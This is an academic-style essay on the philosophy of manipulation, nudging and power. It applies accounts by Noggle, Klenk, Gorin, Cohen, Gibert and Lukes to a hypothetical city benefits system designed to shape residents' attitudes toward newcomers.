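Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks apply to them. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. The account's main difficulty is pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he cooked. Mark is pressuring Carola, but he isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

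In a 2025 book, Noggle extended the account to cover pressure. He now argues that manipulation induces mistakes, and that one kind of mistake is giving in to pressure against one's better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether this will convince people, and there is reason for doubt. Carola may judge, correctly, that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, in which case she makes no mistake. The admitting officer doesn't seem to make one either.

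Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King start from pressure instead. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't persuaded that the drug is a good idea, and could refuse, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves a great deal. But some manipulation, such as pure misdirection, involves no pressure, so most defenders of the view claim only that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative.

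On several recent accounts, manipulators interfere with people's ability to respond to reasons. Jason Hanna suggests that a manipulator intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target deliberate less well. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit their victims' reasoning instead of bypassing it, so that the victims either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that "reasons" can mean moral reasons, self-interested ones or other kinds, and that nobody can properly test these accounts until their defenders specify which.

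*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) raises the further problem that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. In Gorin's example, I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, I give you only sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. You believed me for good reasons and were better off for it, yet if you read about the plan in my diary, you could fairly say that I had been manipulating you. Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and added that it need not damage the target's rationality.

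Michael Klenk's account is similar but doesn't require a deliberate failure. He holds that manipulators are careless about reasons, choosing a method because it works and not because it shows the other person a reason. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares this to the difference between lying and bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses to mean talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The account may be too broad. One of Barnhill's examples is asking someone on a date in a cute, flirtatious way, which she thinks need not be manipulative. People flirt because it works, and seldom to draw attention to reasons. Klenk could reply that flirting is a harmless form of manipulation, but then learning that B is manipulation too would tell us little about it.

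Instead of defining manipulation strictly, Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many of certain features they have and how strongly. The features include an intention to operate the target like a mechanism, getting inside the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects the target doesn't want, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. Since none of these is necessary, a single counterexample can't refute his account. The drawback is that much ordinary tact counts as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and Cohen accepts that manipulation is not inherently bad.

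### The accounts applied to the city

None of these philosophers discusses the city, so the verdicts in the table are this reference's own application of their accounts. The verdicts assume that residents in D don't know why their payments are late, and that residents in E know the terms, since the terms couldn't influence them otherwise.

| Is it manipulation? | A: open security | B: security with a secret aim | C: false safety | D: deliberate insecurity | E: benefits for attitudes | F: side effect |
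|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Trickery (1996) | No | Depends on officials' own views | Yes | Depends on officials' own views | No | No |
| Induced mistakes (2025) | No | Depends on what changed | Yes | Depends on what changed | Only if residents act against their own judgement | Unclear |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless it is coercion | No |
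| Worse response to reasons (Hanna, Renzo) | No | Depends on what changed | Yes | Depends on what changed | Arguable | No |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Cluster of features | Hardly at all | To some degree | Strongly | Strongly | To some degree | Weakly |

In C, residents form false beliefs about their own safety because the city wants them to. This is manipulation on every account except the pressure account, whose defenders don't claim that it covers all manipulation. None of the accounts counts A as manipulation, since nobody chose security as a way of influencing attitudes.

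The verdicts on B vary most. On the hidden-influence account, B is manipulation, but it is less clear what is hidden. Residents in A may be just as unaware that regular payments are changing their view of newcomers, and B differs from A only in that the officials conceal their aim. So anyone who calls B manipulation but not A is relying on the version of the account that concerns hidden intentions.

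The trickery account gives an odd result for B because it judges by the manipulator's own standards. If officials sincerely believe that newcomers deserve a warmer welcome, they aren't trying to make anyone's attitudes worse, so on this account they aren't manipulating anyone. The same policy would be manipulation if the officials thought tolerance naive and wanted it only to attract cheap labour. Gorin similarly objects that Noggle's 1996 account overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which manipulators believe they are steering people toward something those people have good reason to do.

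Cohen's approach places B in the middle. Officials intend to steer the residents' attitudes, they aren't open about it, and people don't expect a benefits office to do this. But the officials don't act directly on anyone's mind. It is unclear whether they exploit a vulnerability, or whether residents would regard greater tolerance as an unwanted effect.

D isn't pressure in the required sense, because payments come late whatever a resident thinks about newcomers. In E, the payments depend on what she says. A resident who expresses support only to keep a benefit she needs makes no mistake, so on Noggle's 2025 account, E doesn't manipulate her. If the benefit were her only home, E would be coercion. Renzo might still count E as manipulation, because a resident who welcomes newcomers to keep her payments does so for the wrong reason, but that reasoning would also make many ordinary incentives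 manipulative.

Nobody in F aims to change attitudes, so F isn't manipulation on any account that requires an intention. Philosophers dispute whether software can have intentions of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one way to avoid that question, which is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. Applying this to F would mean asking whether the designers should have checked how a system that controls people's homes and incomes would affect those people's attitudes.

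### Is safety a reason to care more about strangers?

Several cells in the table depend on which quantity changed in the residents. In variant B the safety is real, so residents who fear less are responding correctly to a fact. The same is true of the resident in the earlier model who supports admission once insurance has halved her possible loss. If a journalist later published the officials' memo, she might be furious, but she would still be insured and have less to lose. In variant C, a resident who learned the truth about the figures would lose her reason to support admission.

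Suppose instead that security doesn't change her estimate of the danger but raises w, the weight she gives the newcomers' interests, from 0.5 to 0.9. She now supports admission, though nothing about the newcomers has changed. The weight their interests deserve doesn't depend on whether her payments arrive on time, so security has made her care more without obviously giving her a reason to. Reading the memo wouldn't help her decide what to do about this, because she can't look up the right value of w as she could the burglary rate.

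One reply is that secure people ought to be generous because they can be generous without serious loss. Many duties do depend on what people can bear to lose. But c already includes what the resident might lose through admission, so raising w on the same grounds would count the reduction in her possible loss twice. To justify raising w, one would have to show that danger itself permits people to favour their own, beyond what the size of their possible loss would justify. If that were true, the permission would lapse once the danger had passed, and safety would be a reason to raise w.

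Perhaps fear had also been distorting her judgement. Gorin discusses a doctor who frames information to partly make up for a severely depressed patient's impaired reasoning, so that the patient can make a decision that fits their own considered judgement. Security could similarly help a resident who had long believed that strangers matter as much as neighbours but was too frightened to live by that belief. It wouldn't help in this sense if she had thought the matter over in calmer times and settled on 0.5, because 0.9 would then be a new view, unsupported by any earlier judgement of her own.

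Security can also help people discover reasons without itself being a reason. A resident who is no longer afraid of newcomers may start talking to them and learn what being turned away would mean for a family. Those conversations might give her reason to change her estimate of b, the benefit of admission, or to conclude that she had been giving the family's interests too little weight.

Hanna's and Renzo's accounts are therefore hard to apply to B. If p or c fell, officials didn't interfere with how the resident responded to her reasons, so B isn't manipulation on either account. If w rose, the verdict depends on how much weight outsiders deserve. If the right weight is close to 0.9, security improved her deliberation, and Hanna would have to say that nobody manipulated her. If there is no right weight, her deliberation changed but didn't get worse. B is clearly manipulation only if she was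 right to give outsiders 0.5, which officials who ran such a scheme would deny. What Renzo adds about wrong reasons doesn't settle it either. A resident with a w of 0.9 welcomes newcomers for their own sake, and that seems to be the right reason, whatever caused her to have it.

The accounts of Gorin and Klenk don't depend on the correct value of w, because they concern how officials chose their method. Another of Gorin's examples is a candidate who cares only about global warming and knows she can't win on it. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then cuts emissions in ways that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were the right ones and people voted for her because of them. By the same reasoning, the officials in B may have acted manipulatively even though the safety is real. It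 matters whether they would have used false figures, as in variant C, if those had been cheaper and just as effective. If so, they didn't care whether residents had a reason to be less afraid.

Even officials who would never fake safety may be careless in Klenk's sense. Residents can learn from security that they have less to fear but not, from security alone, why outsiders deserve more weight. Officials who use it to raise w therefore can't have chosen it for revealing such a reason. Hanna's account gives no verdict in this case, but on Klenk's, B is fairly clearly manipulation if officials use it to make people care more, and may not be if they use it only to make people less afraid.

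### From single decisions to lasting values

Most of these theories are about how one person gets another to make a particular choice. Robert Goodin, for example, counts an influence as manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the target's "putative will", the decision they would otherwise have made. Writers on free will discuss cases where someone's values are replaced wholesale. In one of Alfred Mele's cases, retold by Gorin, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into wanting to work harder and to remove the values that held her back. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that few philosophers have explored how such cases relate to everyday manipulation. Influence through circumstances falls somewhere between the two, since it may change a person more deeply than a guilt trip does but is slower and less complete than brainwashing.

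The political theorist Alan Ware did include lasting changes in his 1981 account, which covers interventions that alter a person's "tastes, lifestyle, values" as well as their choices. The manipulator must also restrict or "structure" the person's alternatives to make the wanted choice more likely, and the person must not know or understand how this affects them. Finally, a moral agent in the manipulator's position would normally be responsible for the results. Variant B fits most of this account. But real security widens people's alternatives, so B meets the condition about alternatives only if "structuring" them can include widening them. Noggle takes "structuring" to refer to how people choose among their options, not to the options themselves, which would make B harder to include.

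The other accounts would need a different point of comparison to cover lasting changes. If a voter plans on Monday to support one candidate and a misleading advertisement changes her mind on Tuesday, the advertisement has overridden her earlier intention. But a child who grows up in the city has no earlier view of newcomers for the system to override, and an adult's earlier view might have changed over ten years anyway.

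They would also need a standard for judging values. On Noggle's 1996 account, a desire falls short if it doesn't match what the person believes they have most reason to do. Suppose that over five years a resident comes to care more about newcomers and also to believe that she owes them more. Her desires would match her beliefs, so she would meet Noggle's standard. She would also meet it if variant D had made her care less about newcomers and believe that she owed them less. An account of lasting change has to allow that a person's values and their beliefs about those values can go wrong together.

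The accounts would have to apply to policies as well as to single acts. No individual payment in variant B looks like manipulation, and the policy is suspect because of the aim behind thousands of them. The policy may outlast that aim. If the officials who wrote the memo retire after two years and their successors keep the system because residents like it, the later years of B look much like A, though the residents' attitudes may still be changing for the reason the first officials intended.

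Finally, acting manipulatively differs from being a victim of manipulation. Klenk argues in his 2022 chapter that behaviour counts as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not anyone intended the result. He developed this view partly to explain how technology without intentions could manipulate people. The view requires an account of which injustices there are, as does Sophie Gibert's view that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right.

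In variant D, the city withholds payments it owes, and this injustice explains why attitudes hardened. In F, the answer depends on whether the conditions that changed people's attitudes were unjust. B is harder, because giving people security is not an injustice. Klenk would probably say that the officials' carelessness about residents' reasons was an injustice, and that it explains why residents received the security. But if other officials had provided the same security for its own sake, residents would have formed the same attitudes without any injustice. Someone who thinks the security alone explains the attitudes could accept that the officials in B behaved manipulatively and still deny that the residents' attitudes are a product of manipulation.

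## What does the debate over nudges settle about designed environments?

People who design cafeterias, pension forms and hospital leaflets steer others by arranging their surroundings, much as the officials in variant B do. The debate about whether they may do so is largely about nudges, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a design feature that predictably steers people's choices without removing options or changing their incentives much. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. A school that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its pupils toward fruit, but banning cake or doubling its price would not be a nudge.

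### Why real security isn't a nudge

Giving people real security changes their incentives, since a resident with insurance has less to lose by admitting newcomers. Variant D withdraws security, which changes incentives in the other direction, and variant E penalizes hostility. Variant C is closest to the definition of a nudge, because false figures on a screen alter neither options nor incentives, but Thaler and Sunstein don't defend lying to people.

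The mechanism is different too. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, analyses a nudge as a feature of the environment that lets people act on their tendency to decide by particular mental shortcuts. A hurried pupil who takes the first acceptable dish is using such a shortcut, but a resident who supports admission because she now has less to lose is not. Some parts of the city's system would still be nudges, such as the order in which it lists vacancies or the flat it pre-selects on a housing form.

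The usual defence of nudges, that people can still choose otherwise, therefore doesn't apply to most of what the city does. Anyone who wants the cake can still take it, but a resident can't opt out of living on a safer street. The main objections to nudges are about who does the steering, whether people can notice and resist it, and whose aims it serves. These objections also apply to the city, because they don't depend on incentives being left unchanged.

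*Expanding the Nudge* extends the debate from how designers arrange options to which options they provide, and argues that both partly determine which preferences people form. If subway stations have no vending machines, commuters may never form the wish for sweets that the machines would have prompted, and then leaving the machines out frustrates no preference. By the same reasoning, a city could shape its residents' values quite freely if it started early enough, which suggests that frustrated preferences are not the only thing to worry about.

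### Does it matter that some design is inevitable?

Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberately choosing how to present options is not manipulative, since the options have to be presented in some way. A doctor describing an operation's risks can say that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, and if she gives both figures, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level.

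The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview on a subway so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. A rival for the job is standing near the door, and Jones deliberately bumps him out just as the doors close, to make him late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable plainly doesn't excuse what Jones did. The encyclopedia credits similar arguments to Douglass and Renzo.

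The case refutes the claim that people may do on purpose whatever they would otherwise do by accident, but it doesn't show that deliberate design is generally wrong. Jones harms his rival, whereas a manager who puts fruit at eye level may be helping her customers. She also can't unlearn that eye-level placement affects what customers choose, so if she arranges the food at random, she does so knowing that on some days more of them will end up with cream puffs.

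A manager can still choose why she puts fruit first. She might do it because fruit spoils fastest, because it is healthy, or because a supplier has paid her. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think the reason matters even when the effect on customers is the same. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They concede that purely rational persuasion may be impossible, since a soft smile or an air of authority can persuade more than the argument it accompanies. But they see a large difference in aim and attitude between someone who happens to smile while offering reasons and someone who sets out to shape the choice.

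Their worry seems too broad if it covers every calculated influence. A doctor who mentions the chance of survival first to avoid terrifying a patient is calculating her influence, but few patients would say she had imposed her will on them. The worry is more convincing when the designer wants something the person hasn't asked for. Writers on nudges have proposed several tests to separate the two kinds of case.

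### Is the influence easy to resist?

The bioethicist Yashar Saghai proposed in 2013 that a nudge must be easy to resist. Roughly, the person must be able to notice the pressure and set it aside with little effort if she wants to. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, also list difficulty of resisting among the reasons influence may be unethical, and give flattery and seduction as examples. They add that a person who could not resist may not be morally responsible for what she did.

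Noticing is the harder requirement to meet. Any pupil can reach past the salad, but those who don't know that the order of the dishes affects them have no particular reason to try. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, illustrates this with people who buy an expensive radio along with a new car. They would never have paid so much for the same radio if the dealer had offered it a day later. Once someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, either by refusing the radio on the first day or by deciding that it is worth buying on the second. Bovens takes this as a sign that they were not fully in control before, because the timing had influenced them without giving them a reason.

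### Could the designers announce it?

Thaler and Sunstein adopt a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not use a policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. But Bovens points out that many nudges "typically work better in the dark". If pupils learn that the school has rearranged the food to improve their diet, the rearrangement may stop working.

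Experiments on defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, give this worry little support. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say so. The form had a default, and the researchers told people about it either beforehand or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still had an effect. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used a default to raise contributions towards cutting carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, some what its purpose was, and some both. None of these disclosures significantly weakened the default's effect.

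Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there is none, and one of these decisions was hypothetical. Still, the results make sense. Someone who keeps a default because changing it is a bother, or because she doesn't much mind, has the same reason to keep it after she learns its purpose, whereas the car buyers had no such reason.

Bruns's design also shows that there are two things to disclose, which Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call the intent and the means of influence. A designer can reveal one while hiding the other. Social media users may know that a platform is trying to get as much of their time as possible, but not that it does this by occasionally showing them posts that are increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.

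Disclosure also helps citizens control how governments nudge them. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt considers the complaint that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control, and so let governments impose their will. He replies that governments can avoid this if their nudges are transparent and under democratic control. On this view, transparency matters less because it helps individuals resist a nudge than because it lets voters get rid of it.

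### Does it serve the person's own ends?

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known test is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. This is mild paternalism about means, a label Sunstein and Thaler accept.

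Many nudges are easy to accept. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him reminders. Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and finally does because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. In each case the person held the goal before the nudge and still holds it afterwards.

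The economist Robert Sugden doubts that many people would admit to a self-control problem like Ted's. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had one. He calls this a preliminary test, and he began his question by telling people that many others believe they have such a problem, which probably encouraged them to agree. But even a much lower figure would mean that plenty of people want help with goals they already have.

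Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes a deeper objection. Thaler and Sunstein need a standard for judging a choice mistaken, and he takes theirs to be the person's "purified" preferences, meaning what she would want if she reasoned without error. But behavioural economists have found that people often have no stable ranking of their options, so correcting their errors may not reveal a settled preference for the designer to serve.

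Sunstein's own example of this is Mary. If her employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she likes it and has no wish to switch. If her employer enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she likes that one just as well. Both defaults pass the test, so her employer can't use it to choose between them. Sunstein thinks the employer then has to work out directly which plan would be better for her. The test would still rule out a plan she disliked.

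### What happens when the intervention changes the ends?

Jonathan used to enjoy talking on the phone while driving, and didn't want anyone to stop him. Vivid warnings changed his mind, and he now can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings made him worse off by his old preferences but better off by his new ones. Sunstein admits that it "may not be entirely comforting" to approve of a nudge because it has altered what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother.

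A single nudge would rarely do this much. Bovens argues that an employee who agrees to put next year's pay rise into her pension, because it is easier to give up money she doesn't have yet, hasn't thereby become frugal. But he thinks repeated nudges can give her a taste for frugality, which would be a real change in her ends. She may discover attractions in saving that she hadn't noticed, grow used to it, or come to see herself as frugal to make sense of what she has been doing.

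In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should make decisions when their values may change. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But if she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

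Suppose, with invented scores, that by her present values conservation work is worth 12 to her and police work is worth 8, but that police work would be worth 13 by the values she would acquire. She should choose conservation if she consults only her present values (12 against 8), but the police if she asks only which job she will be happier in once she is doing it (13 against 12). "As judged by herself" therefore supports either answer, depending on when she judges.

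Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. With equal weights, police work scores 10.5 and Aneri should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her later values get more than 80% of the weight. He thinks the weights should partly reflect how closely a person's earlier and later selves are connected, for instance by memories, shared values, or sacrifices one has made for the other.

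Another of his cases shows why later approval isn't enough to settle the matter. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and value having that child above any other she might have had. She would be glad of her choice, but that seems a poor reason to make it. Cheragh, by contrast, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet. She would regret writing it, but she would also regret not writing it. So if the own-ends test is applied afterwards, both of Mary's health plans pass and neither of Cheragh's options does.

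Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences like these, since people might be happy whatever they chose. They suggest that considering people's welfare may settle some of these cases, although it is hard to compare lives that are good in such different ways. The designer then has to decide what a good life is for someone else, which the test was meant to avoid.

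### Effects on character

Nudges may also affect people's ability to run their own lives. Bovens asks whether people gain self-control when a designer steers them toward their own goals, and warns that short-term and long-term effects can differ. A pupil who eats well because the cafeteria puts fruit first gets the diet she wanted, but she hasn't practised resisting cake and may do badly at a university with a different cafeteria. On the other hand, a few years of eating fruit may give her a taste for it.

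Schubert (2015) thinks this kind of effect is more serious than any loss of autonomy in a single choice. He argues that nudging hardly compromises autonomy, properly understood, but may weaken people's ability to take a creative part in shaping who they become. The concern is more pressing for an environment that someone lives in for decades than for a cafeteria. But it isn't an objection to every comfortable environment, because insecurity can also leave people little time to shape themselves, as when a tenant spends her evenings worrying about eviction.

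### How much nudges achieve

Philosophers often write as if nudges were powerful. *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), a meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 400 estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, about 67% of nudged people would be above the median of those who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

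Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work, which inflates such averages. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their corrected average was 0.04, with an uncertainty range that reached down to zero. That would put about 52% above the midpoint. The average covers very different interventions, so some nudges may work well while many do nothing.

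Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining the full records of two large American nudge units, which run such trials for governments. Across 126 trials with about 23 million people, nudges raised take-up of the intended behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Small effects can still matter in large populations. For example, the order of names on a ballot paper has a small but well-documented effect on votes.

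Most of these studies measured what people did soon after a nudge, such as whether they enrolled or paid on time. They don't show that a designed environment changes anyone's values, or how strong its influence is when the design differs for each person.

### Environments that adjust to each person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a "hypernudge", in a 2017 article of that name. A hypernudge uses data about a person to shape what she sees, records how she responds and adjusts what she sees next, while also learning from how everyone else responds. An ordinary nudge, such as a row of salads in a cafeteria, is the same for everyone and stays where the manager put it.

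Some invented figures show how personalisation could make this influence much stronger. Suppose a website has five possible layouts, each of which sways a different tenth of its visitors. If everyone sees the same layout, it sways 10%. If the system learns which layout works on whom, it can sway up to 50%, although no layout has become any harder to resist. Each layout would pass Saghai's test, which doesn't account for the fact that a visitor who resists one will soon see another. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, name personalisation and opacity as factors that make online manipulation worse. They also admit that they have trouble resisting the feed and the inbox themselves. One of them routinely dismisses the screen-time warnings they installed, which are easier to resist than the feed, and the other deleted email from their phone but now logs in through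 the browser.

Personalisation also makes publicity harder. Anyone in the queue can see where the salads are, and a parent or journalist can complain about their placement on everyone's behalf. When each visitor sees a different page, nobody can tell from their own screen what the system is doing to others. The company could publish its general aim and the data it uses and still be unable to explain why a particular person saw a particular page. Yeung doubts that notifying people and asking for their consent solves the problem.

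In the city, the system could adjust the speed of payments or the length of leases for each household, based on how its members' attitudes responded. This would be stronger than a hypernudge, because it would change people's incentives as well as what they see. A resident who compared leases with her neighbour might notice a difference but would have no way of knowing its purpose.

### The tests applied to variants A and B

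Residents receive the same security in A and B, so the two are hard to distinguish by some of the tests, including resistibility. In either variant, a resident can still vote against newcomers, but she can't easily stop feeling safer, and she would lose a lot by refusing the insurance just to protect her opinions. If security raises w, the weight she gives to outsiders, resistibility becomes even harder to assess, because by the time w has reached 0.9 she no longer wants to resist. Since A is no easier to resist than B, and open, reliable benefits are hardly an abuse, an influence can evidently be legitimate without being easy to resist.

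The own-ends test can't distinguish A from B either. Nearly everyone wants payments to arrive on time, whatever they think of newcomers, so the security passes in both variants. The shift in attitudes also passes if it happens only because the resident has less to lose, since she then supports admitting newcomers based on values she already held.

Suppose instead that the danger stays the same and w rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Admission is then worth −3 to her by her old values (5 minus 8) and +1 by her new ones (9 minus 8). On Pettigrew's approach, equal weights give −1, and admission serves her ends only if her new values get more than three quarters of the weight. Pettigrew was asking how people should choose for themselves, but in the city officials would set that weight. They could hardly claim to be neutral if they had also produced the values they were weighing. Pettigrew ties the weights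 partly to shared values, which helps a little, because the more the city changed a resident's values, the less her later approval would count.

Publicity does separate the two, because only the officials in B hide what the security is for. Their secrecy is harder to excuse because the default experiments suggest that openness need not have spoiled the effect. The officials may have feared that residents would resist or that voters would cancel the scheme, but neither fear is a reason to hide the aim from them.

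If the officials announced their aim and voters approved it, the policy would pass the publicity test. Hausman and Welch's objection would still apply to the residents who voted against it, because the majority would be using the benefits system to change what the minority cared about.

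## Can shaping people's conditions be wrong without being manipulation?

Residents who are outvoted on an openly announced plan to change their attitudes can object that nobody, not even a majority, should have that much control over what they care about. They can make this objection without claiming that anyone tricked or pressured them.

Manipulation can also be innocent. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat Allen Wood's example of a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having guards remove him, and may deserve praise for it. Wood also notes that people call social media manipulative to explain what is wrong with it, which would explain little if "manipulative" simply meant that the influence was wrong. Something other than manipulation itself must make the bad cases wrong, and it may be present without manipulation too. Some philosophers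 think it is infringing a right, while others focus on the power one party has over another.

### Is manipulation ever wrong in itself?

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that nothing is wrong simply because it is manipulation. Most philosophers say that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses the target's reasoning, or influences it non-rationally. Gibert rejects this "Reasoning View" in the introduction to her 2023 article (Soziopolis, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023). On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference.

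*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) retells several of Gibert's cases. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he starts taking bad risks. In each case somebody ends up reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks nobody has been wronged.

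Parmer replies that the ethics of such tactics are disputed. Even if they are permissible, that may be because bargaining, litigation and sport have conventions that allow them for the sake of what the competition achieves. Manipulation could still be wrong by default, just as locking people up is, even though the police can lock up a hostage taker without wronging him. Whoever is right, Gibert's cases do little to excuse the officials in variant B, who secretly use real security to change attitudes, because people who claim housing benefit haven't agreed to compete with the housing office.

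Gibert also has to identify a right that each case of wrongful manipulation infringes. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue and go out with Molly instead. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference, and such a theory would have to forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly holds that we should have independent reason to believe in any such right.

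Massimo Renzo, who has also criticised Gibert's view, argues that manipulation is a wrong of its own. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks manipulators take over a person's ability to act for reasons and turn it against itself to serve their own ends. This is a special way of using someone as a means, so we don't need to find a further right that manipulation violates. The account applies even if I manipulate you into achieving your own goal, because I am still imposing on you my aim that you achieve it.

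This explains why good intentions wouldn't excuse the officials in B, but it doesn't show that B is manipulation. The officials rely on residents to respond to their new circumstances, but so does a government that openly improves unemployment insurance and expects people to take longer to find a suitable job. Renzo's verdict on B therefore still depends on what changed in the residents.

### Which right does variant B infringe?

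Gibert could easily identify a violated right in variants C, D and E. In C the city misleads residents about their safety, in D it withholds money it owes them, and in E it penalises them for their opinions. A violated right is harder to identify in B, where residents receive everything they are entitled to and are safer than before.

Perhaps the officials in B infringe a right not to be misled. They could do this without lying, as Molly misled Tom by saying something true. Residents naturally assume that a benefits office exists only to pay benefits, and the officials don't correct them. But keeping quiet wrongs people only if they were entitled to an explanation, so this right depends on a right to an explanation.

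A right against interference with one's mind would cover more, but it could cover too much. If it ruled out every deliberate attempt to change people's attitudes through their circumstances, a school couldn't seat children from different neighbourhoods together in the hope that they would become friends.

An example from the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar suggests a narrower version. Suppose someone could help other people by cutting off a little of your hair while you slept, and you would never find out. This wouldn't harm you, but it would still be wrong without your consent, because you have authority over your own body. A resident might say that she has the same authority over her values. But cutting your hair acts directly on your body, whereas the officials in B change only payments and leases, which it is their job to set. Authority over your own values doesn't obviously include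 authority over everything that affects them.

The most promising candidate is a right to have officials use public powers only for the purposes the public granted them for. English law has a similar principle. In 1984 Leicester City Council, which opposed apartheid, barred a rugby club from a council recreation ground after some of its players joined a tour of South Africa and the club declined to put as much pressure on them as the council wanted. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1985 that the council had acted unlawfully. The council was using a penalty to change the club's stance, so the case resembles E more than B. But the principle that a good cause doesn't justify misusing a public power applies to both.

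There are reasons to accept this right that don't depend on the example of the city, so it isn't ad hoc. But it differs from the rights Gibert has in mind, because a taxpayer who has never claimed a benefit and whose opinions never changed has it too, and to the same degree. Her complaint is about what officials did with their power, not about interference with her. B may therefore be an abuse of power even if it infringes nobody's right against interference.

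### Power that prevents conflict

Political scientists once measured power mainly by watching who won open disputes. Critics pointed out that powerful people can also stop a dispute from starting, for instance by keeping an issue off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a "third dimension" of power, the ability to shape what people want so that they have no grievance to raise.

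Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago introduced air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel was the dominant employer, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to delay the issue without the company openly doing much.

Variant D could work similarly. Residents with late payments and short leases might blame newcomers for the shortage of money and housing, and never ask why the city pays late. City hall wouldn't have to defend its policy, because nobody would be attacking it. Residents would then have a reason to object to D beyond the money they are owed, because the policy also takes away their wish to complain.

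Every upbringing shapes what people want, so Lukes has to say when this counts as power over them. He says it does when it goes against their real interests, which he explains as what they would want if they could choose independently of the powerful party. In Gary this was fairly easy to judge, since few people want to breathe polluted air. It is much harder in B, because the residents are safer and whether they should welcome newcomers was the very question that divided the city.

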